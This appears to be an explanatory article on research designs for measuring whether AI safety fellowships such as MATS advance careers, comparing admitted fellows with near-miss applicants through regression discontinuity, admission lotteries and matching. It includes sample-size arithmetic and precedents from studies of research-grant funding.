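Among 59 fellows in MATS cohort 9.0, admissions reviewers' scores explained 18% of the variation in mentor ratings. MATS found that knowing whether a fellow had a referee from an AI safety organization explained no more of it. The analysis covered only where the referee worked, so a detailed letter could still be informative.

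Some employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation for each fellow, with separate scores for research taste, speed, communication and independence. In MATS's existing ratings, mentors' scores followed one overall impression. If that happened again, an employer would learn little more from four scores than from one. Asking mentors for examples, such as a time when the fellow abandoned a bad idea without prompting, might make the separate scores more useful.

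Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Some mentors already use a shorter version for admission. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project and present what they find. Kidd prefers this kind of test because it resembles the actual work. The coding test, by contrast, predicted admission but not mentors' ratings.

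### Degrees and the type of job

Employers' accounts of what they need vary on whether a PhD is necessary. OpenAI opened its 2026–27 safety fellowship to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, but an employer can take risks on fellows that it might not take on permanent staff. According to Kidd, about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD and 20% don't yet have a bachelor's degree. Those figures describe MATS admissions, and neither Kidd nor Teichman reports what share of safety teams' hires have a PhD.

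The type of job probably matters more than the employer. Teichman found that the frontier AI companies separate safety research from the engineering needed to put its results into products. The engineering jobs require skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the companies often fill these jobs with their own staff. Neither a fellowship nor a doctorate prepares people well for this work, because outsiders have no access to the systems involved. Research jobs are more open to people from either route.

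For research jobs, most technical organizations wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing agenda, which MATS mentors also tend to reward. A majority expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. Employers also described research taste as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Kidd's response to critics is that people can learn taste on the job, but that depends on senior colleagues having time to teach it, and employers are short of senior people.

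AI has already changed which technical skills employers value. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers do, because senior engineers notice when the generated code is badly designed. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. According to Kidd, some companies had changed their coding interviews by early 2026 to allow AI assistance, while MATS still tried to detect it in its test. A candidate's score on a test without AI may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would do the job.

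## Designing a study that could settle the question

Short programs already have much of the data a better study would need. They score their applicants and have contact details for those they reject, whose later jobs and papers are often public. Thomas-Walters, whose audit found no program that had published a comparison group, proposed using these records to compare narrowly admitted fellows with *near-miss applicants*, who scored just below the admission threshold.

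### Following near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publication as a secondary one. Counting from the decision gives both groups the same starting date, but some MATS fellows would have barely finished by the 18-month check. Someone who starts two months after the decision, does the 12-week main phase and stays for a 12-month extension finishes about 17 months after it. The researchers would have to decide in advance whether an extension counts as a job. A second check after three years would show more.

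Program staff would take applicants' scores from a past round, find the lowest score that earned a place, and select the people who scored just above or just below it. Researchers would then look up each person's job on LinkedIn and papers in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to answer a survey.

Public records can still favor the fellows, because programs advertise their alumni's jobs and papers. Suppose 60% of each group work in AI safety, but the researchers can find current jobs for 95% of the fellows and only 80% of the near-misses. If they count everyone they can't find as working elsewhere, they will get rates of 57% and 48%, a false nine-point effect. Reporting the share of each group they found would expose the problem.

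Applicants gave their information for an admission decision, so using it to study careers would serve a new purpose. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking past applicants for consent or preparing a legitimate-interests assessment, which is a written justification for using personal data without consent. Either way, the analysts would see codes instead of names, and future application forms could include a checkbox for research use. Asking past applicants for consent could bias the results, since rejected applicants who have done well may be more willing to agree.

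The researchers should also preregister the study by publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the results. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021) examined 45 political science studies that compared cases on either side of a threshold. Results that just reached statistical significance outnumbered those that just missed it by about three to one. The pattern was no weaker in studies that used automated methods for a key analytical choice, so it is more likely that weak results went unpublished than that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance.

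Preregistration can't fully prevent selective reporting for past cohorts because, as one reader of the audit pointed out, a program could run the comparison privately and share its data only if the result was flattering. A commitment to publish the results for a cohort that hasn't yet reached 18 months would be more convincing.

Finally, whoever decides which jobs count as AI safety shouldn't know who got into the fellowship. LinkedIn makes this difficult because profiles usually list it. One researcher could copy each person's current job, leaving out any training programs, and pass the list to a colleague to classify.

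### Regression discontinuity

Near-miss applicants are still a little weaker on paper than the people just above them. *Regression discontinuity* allows for this. It requires a score for every applicant and a rule that gives places only to people above a cutoff. Researchers fit one line relating scores to outcomes for people below the cutoff and another for people above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

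In a hypothetical program, applicants who score at least 70 out of 100 become fellows. Among rejected applicants, the share who later work in AI safety rises steadily from 40% at a score of 60 to 50% just below 70. Among fellows, it rises from 62% at 70 to 72% at 80. If people are spread evenly over these scores, the average within ten points of the cutoff is 67% for fellows and 45% for rejected applicants, a gap of 22 points. Only 12 of those points come from the jump at the cutoff, and the other ten come from the fellows' higher scores.

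Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explain that the main assumption is that average outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if nobody had received a place. The greatest threat is that someone can move a particular candidate over the cutoff. For instance, an admissions officer who liked a candidate in conversation might raise a 69 to a 71. The fellows just above the cutoff would then include people with an advantage that the original scores missed.

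Researchers can't prove the assumption, but they can look for signs that it fails. An unusual number of people just above the cutoff would suggest that staff had adjusted scores. A jump at the cutoff in papers published before applying would suggest that the two groups already differed. Researchers can also test for a jump at a score that didn't affect admission, such as 60 in the invented program.

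Many programs have too few applicants, or scores that are too coarse, to fit reliable lines. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) describes an alternative that treats everyone in a narrow window around the cutoff as if a coin toss had decided who got in. This works with small groups and whole-number ratings, but it requires the stronger assumption that scores inside the window are unrelated to outcomes. In the invented program, where the true effect is 12 points, a window of ten score points on each side of the cutoff would give an estimate of the full 22. A window of one score point would give 13, but would include only a tenth as many people.

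### Why MATS has no single threshold

MATS has a central score, but it doesn't decide who gets a place. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the process for summer 2026. A language model screened about 2,200 applications and graded those that passed. Roughly 600 top scorers could then apply to streams, each led by a mentor or group of mentors, who ranked their own applicants. An applicant who missed the central cutoff by a point therefore narrowly missed the chance to apply to mentors, but may not have been close to getting a place.

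MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* shows that advancing gave the lowest scorers little chance of getting into the program. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced by the regular route, and none of the 892 people who had not advanced by any route. Comparing people on either side of a cutoff can't show what the program does if almost nobody on either side gets in.

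The cutoff wasn't sharp either. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants to the empirical track reached the mentors, compared with 31% of the middle fifth, 58% of the next fifth and nearly all of the top fifth. Some low scorers may have advanced through another research track. Others advanced as exceptions, including 14 with excellent coding tests and 133 whom a language model had matched to particular streams. MATS gives the cutoff as 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 4, but that can't be the score that excluded the 892 people who didn't advance, because they averaged 1.78.

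The relevant thresholds are the cutoffs in each mentor's own ranking of applicants, and there are dozens of them. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a stream may have only one or two places. Mentors in interpretability streams give more weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in control streams favor software engineering and soft skills, so the same applicant can narrowly miss a place in one stream and rank first in another.

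Economists have solved a similar problem for New York City's high schools, many of which rank applicants by their own criteria. *Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) estimated each student's chance of a place from the schools they listed and how close they came to each school's cutoff. It compared students who had the same chance but received different offers. Schools with an A on the city's report card raised math scores modestly, by much less than a simple comparison of students suggested.

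That method relies on a fixed matching rule that researchers can reconstruct, but MATS's process is looser. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream, and 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list.

The waitlist is a simpler comparison group. For summer 2026, about 120 people received offers, and about 63 others whom mentors had ranked went on the waitlist. The waitlisted applicants came much closer to a place than those who missed the central cutoff. But mentors ranked them lower than the people who received offers, and some may have got in when others declined. Researchers could reduce the difference in ranking by comparing the last person each stream admitted with the first it waitlisted, but that would use only part of an already small group.

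### How many people the study needs

Suppose 50% of near-miss applicants work in AI safety after 18 months, and researchers want to detect a rise to 65% among fellows. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the program has no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This second figure is the study's *power*. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people in each:

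(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 170 per group, or 340 people in total.

A discontinuity design needs more people than a randomized trial, because the score and admission are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate that a randomized trial is 2.75 times as efficient if scores follow a bell curve and four times as efficient if they are evenly spread. A discontinuity design would therefore need about 935 people in the first case and 1,360 in the second, compared with 340 for a randomized trial.

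The table shows how many rounds each program would need to supply 170 fellows for a simple comparison, or 680 (half of 1,360) for a discontinuity design. Pivotal is a nine-week research fellowship in London.

| Program | Fellows per round | Rounds for 170 fellows | Rounds for 680 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 108 | 2 | 7 |
| ARENA | about 30 | 6 | 23 |
| Pivotal | about 25 | 7 | 28 |
| LASR Labs | 12–16 | 11–15 | 43–57 |

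Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that straight lines describe the outcomes across the whole range of scores, so that every fellow helps to estimate the jump. If only people near the cutoff are informative, a large dataset can contain very few useful cases. Stommes and colleagues cite elections for US governors, which provide about 200 cases, most of them not close. They found that most of the political science studies they could reanalyze were too small to detect anything but large effects.

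Admission also doesn't fully determine who attends. About 90% of the people offered a place in MATS for summer 2026 accepted, and some near-misses will get in later, since roughly a quarter of that round's applicants had applied before. If 90% of admitted applicants and 20% of near-misses eventually attend, admission raises attendance by 70 percentage points. A 15-point benefit from attending would appear as a 10.5-point gap between the groups. Dividing that gap by 0.7 recovers the 15 points, but detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many people.

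Pooling several programs is the obvious way to reach these numbers. One MATS round, two ARENA courses, one Pivotal cohort and one LASR round would together supply about 200 fellows. Researchers would restate each applicant's score as its distance from that program's cutoff, an approach Cattaneo and Titiunik describe for studies with several thresholds. The pooled average would mostly reflect MATS and couldn't show whether ARENA works better than Pivotal. Researchers would also need to identify people who applied to more than one program, because someone MATS narrowly rejected may be a LASR fellow.

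A study that finds no significant effect could easily be misread as showing that a program doesn't work. With 170 people in each group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a measured gain of five points would be consistent with anything from a loss of five to a gain of 15. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to choose the smallest worthwhile gain in advance and then show that the plausible range falls below it.

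### Evidence from research grants

Thomas-Walters cites two precedents from 2018. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee evaluated a start-up accelerator that scored its applicants numerically. *The Matthew effect in science funding*, by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, followed recent PhD graduates who had applied for a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. The funder used a hard threshold, so every winner had a higher score than every unsuccessful applicant. The table compares the two ranks just below the threshold with the two just above.

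| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also accumulated about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the original grant. Applicants at neighboring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such differences, so the winners were probably not just better researchers.

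Part of the gap arose because people who had just missed out were less likely to apply for a midcareer grant. If the narrow winners had also applied at a rate of 40% but kept their own success rate, about 18% of them would have won one instead of 26%. A fellowship rejection could discourage people in the same way, which would make the program look more beneficial in a near-miss study than it is.

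Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications, citations or h-index at the threshold. The grant advanced people's careers without measurably increasing their research output. A study of fellowships should therefore report jobs and papers separately, because a program could improve one and leave the other unchanged.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication, found a smaller effect across 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early-career winners later received further funding, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among people near the threshold, the rates were 20% and 18%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of the 11-point overall gap therefore seems to reflect existing differences between the two groups rather than the effect of winning.

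Only 1,699 (4%) of the 40,369 early-career applicants in that comparison were close enough to the threshold to use. Most of the funders also had no hard cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one from past decisions, as a study of MATS would have to.

The replication also found that, among people who applied again, those who had narrowly missed the earlier grant had more highly cited work than those who had narrowly won it. The more likely explanation is that only the stronger unsuccessful applicants reapplied, since the difference disappeared when the researchers included those who hadn't reapplied. Previous research had interpreted the difference as a sign that failure makes people stronger. Similarly, comparing the papers of only the fellows and near-misses who are still in AI safety would leave out the near-misses who gave up, and could make the program look harmful.

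### Objections to studying the threshold

A discontinuity design measures the program's effect on people who barely got in, and some organizers think those people matter least. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety courses, including ML4Good's, said that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that in their experience people who barely get in almost never end up among the best.

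Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program, so its effect may be largest near the threshold. But even if the program brings in the most additional people there, it could add more value through its strongest applicants. Suppose it brings three exceptional researchers into the field six months early, and each does ten times as much good in a year as a typical researcher. That adds the equivalent of 15 years of typical work. If the program also gives two marginal fellows five-year careers they wouldn't otherwise have had, that adds another ten years, but a study of applicants near the threshold would detect only those ten.

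The threshold result would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, since the extra places would go to people near the threshold. It would be much less useful for deciding whether the program should exist.

A fixed admission standard suits the method well if staff set it before scoring and apply it without exceptions. The same rater's objection, that cutoffs aren't arbitrary at programs that admit everyone who meets such a standard, is therefore less serious than it sounds.

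Kidd was concerned about delay, because the outcomes MATS cares about most, such as new organizations and leading roles at existing ones, typically appear six to 18 months after the program. A study of past cohorts would avoid much of that wait, and Thomas-Walters pointed out that it wouldn't require any mentor to take a different fellow. But summer 2026 was the first MATS round with a central review, and its 18-month outcomes won't be available until autumn 2027. To study earlier rounds, researchers would have to piece together the decisions of individual streams.

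### A lottery among similar applicants

In response to the audit, one reader with a background in global health suggested that for one round MATS admit people at random from its best applicants. Randomly chosen groups differ only by chance, so researchers wouldn't need to assume anything about how scores relate to outcomes.

Kidd objected that every cohort counts because he expects human-level AI within a few years, and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the most valuable mentors. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them work with anyone else. Kidd described mentors as the program's main client and said that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

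A partial lottery would address some of these objections. In what Owen and Varian call a tie-breaker design, the top applicants get places, the bottom ones don't, and a lottery decides among the rest. They cite a study of college aid in Nebraska that worked this way. The table applies their formula to the earlier example, assuming evenly spread scores and places for half the people in the study.

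| Who enters the draw | People needed altogether |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a pure discontinuity design) | 1,360 |
| The middle third | about 830 |
| The middle half | about 590 |
| Everyone (a randomized trial) | 340 |

Most programs can admit far fewer than half of their applicants. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that other arrangements are more efficient in that case, such as giving everyone above a certain score the same chance of a place and everyone below it a smaller chance. Programs could also limit the study to finalists whom mentors would be happy to accept.

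For example, MATS could let mentors fill 80 of 120 places as usual and name 80 more people they would accept for the other 40. Drawing lots for those 40 places would produce 40 fellows and 40 near-misses in each round, so reaching 170 per group would take five rounds. With three rounds a year and 18 months of follow-up, the results would arrive about three years after the first draw, which would be very slow for anyone who shares Kidd's expectations about AI.

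The loss of quality would probably be small. If mentors chose the better half of those 80 people themselves, they would rate that half an average of 0.8 standard deviations above the whole group. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the mentors' ratings and later output, the draw would lower output by 0.16 standard deviations per place, or about 0.05 averaged over all 120 fellows. The loss could be larger for the few mentors Kidd is most concerned about, but MATS could exempt them.

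Mentors would have to respect the draw, because quietly finding room for a favorite afterward would damage the comparison. Owen and Varian describe this problem in an early experiment in Lanarkshire, Scotland, on whether daily milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most, which badly damaged the comparison.

Readers also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. Some thought it harsh to let chance decide at a critical point in someone's career. Others replied that rankings of good applicants are already [largely noise], so an open lottery may be fairer than a ranking that looks more precise than it is. One reader suggested giving people who lost the draw a certificate saying they had qualified, to ease their disappointment. The certificate might also help them find jobs, in which case the study would underestimate the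 value of being selected for MATS.

Kidd asked what MATS would gain from the result. The reader who had proposed the trial answered that it could show how the program helps. For instance, if the program got people more jobs but not better ones, MATS could adjust its training.

### Comparing a program with a PhD

These designs compare a place in the program with whatever the near-misses did instead, which might be a job, another fellowship or a PhD. They don't compare a short program with a doctorate specifically. Researchers couldn't solve this by picking out the near-misses who started a PhD, because those people chose a PhD and a university admitted them, so they would no longer resemble the fellows.

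A near-miss study could answer the narrower question of whether a fellowship helps someone who is already doing a PhD. If doctoral students made up a quarter of the sample, the study would need four times as many people to estimate the effect on them as precisely as the effect on all participants.

To compare the two routes, researchers could follow people who were offered both a fellowship and a PhD place in the same year. Admission to both removes much of the difference in ability between the groups. But those who took the fellowship may have been more determined to work on AI safety or more convinced that time was short, and both attitudes affect where people work later. Few people hold both offers. If 15 a year did and they split evenly between the routes, reaching 170 in each group would take 23 years. Some would also avoid the choice by deferring the PhD.

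Matching would provide a larger sample. Researchers would pair each fellow who has no PhD with a new doctoral student who has the same number of papers, started in the same year and has stated an interest in AI safety. Some fellows would have no match. For example, ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a physicist with a PhD from Columbia and more than 25 publications, who is too experienced to compare with a first-year student.

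Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose half of the fellows and a quarter of the students are already determined to work in AI safety, and that this determination makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to do so. The fellows' rate would then be ten percentage points higher even if the two routes had identical effects. Asking both groups about their plans before they start would help, but it would require a new study because old application forms didn't all ask the same questions.

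A funder that supports both routes could recruit people who have a PhD offer and are willing to take either route, then randomly assign them funding for the doctorate or for a fellowship followed by a period of independent research. This would provide the most convincing evidence, but few people would let a lottery decide their next five years. The results would apply only to people who were undecided, but those are also the people who most need the answer.

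All of these designs need long follow-up. After 18 months, nearly everyone in the doctoral group would still be a student, so a count of jobs would automatically favor the fellowship. The median time to finish a computing doctorate is 5.7 years, so a fair comparison of jobs would have to wait at least seven or eight years after both groups start. Researchers could compare publications sooner, adjusting for person-years of research, but early counts would miss any advantage that a doctorate gives later in a career. A study that began in 2027 would report on careers in about 2035, and both the programs and the jobs may have changed greatly by then.
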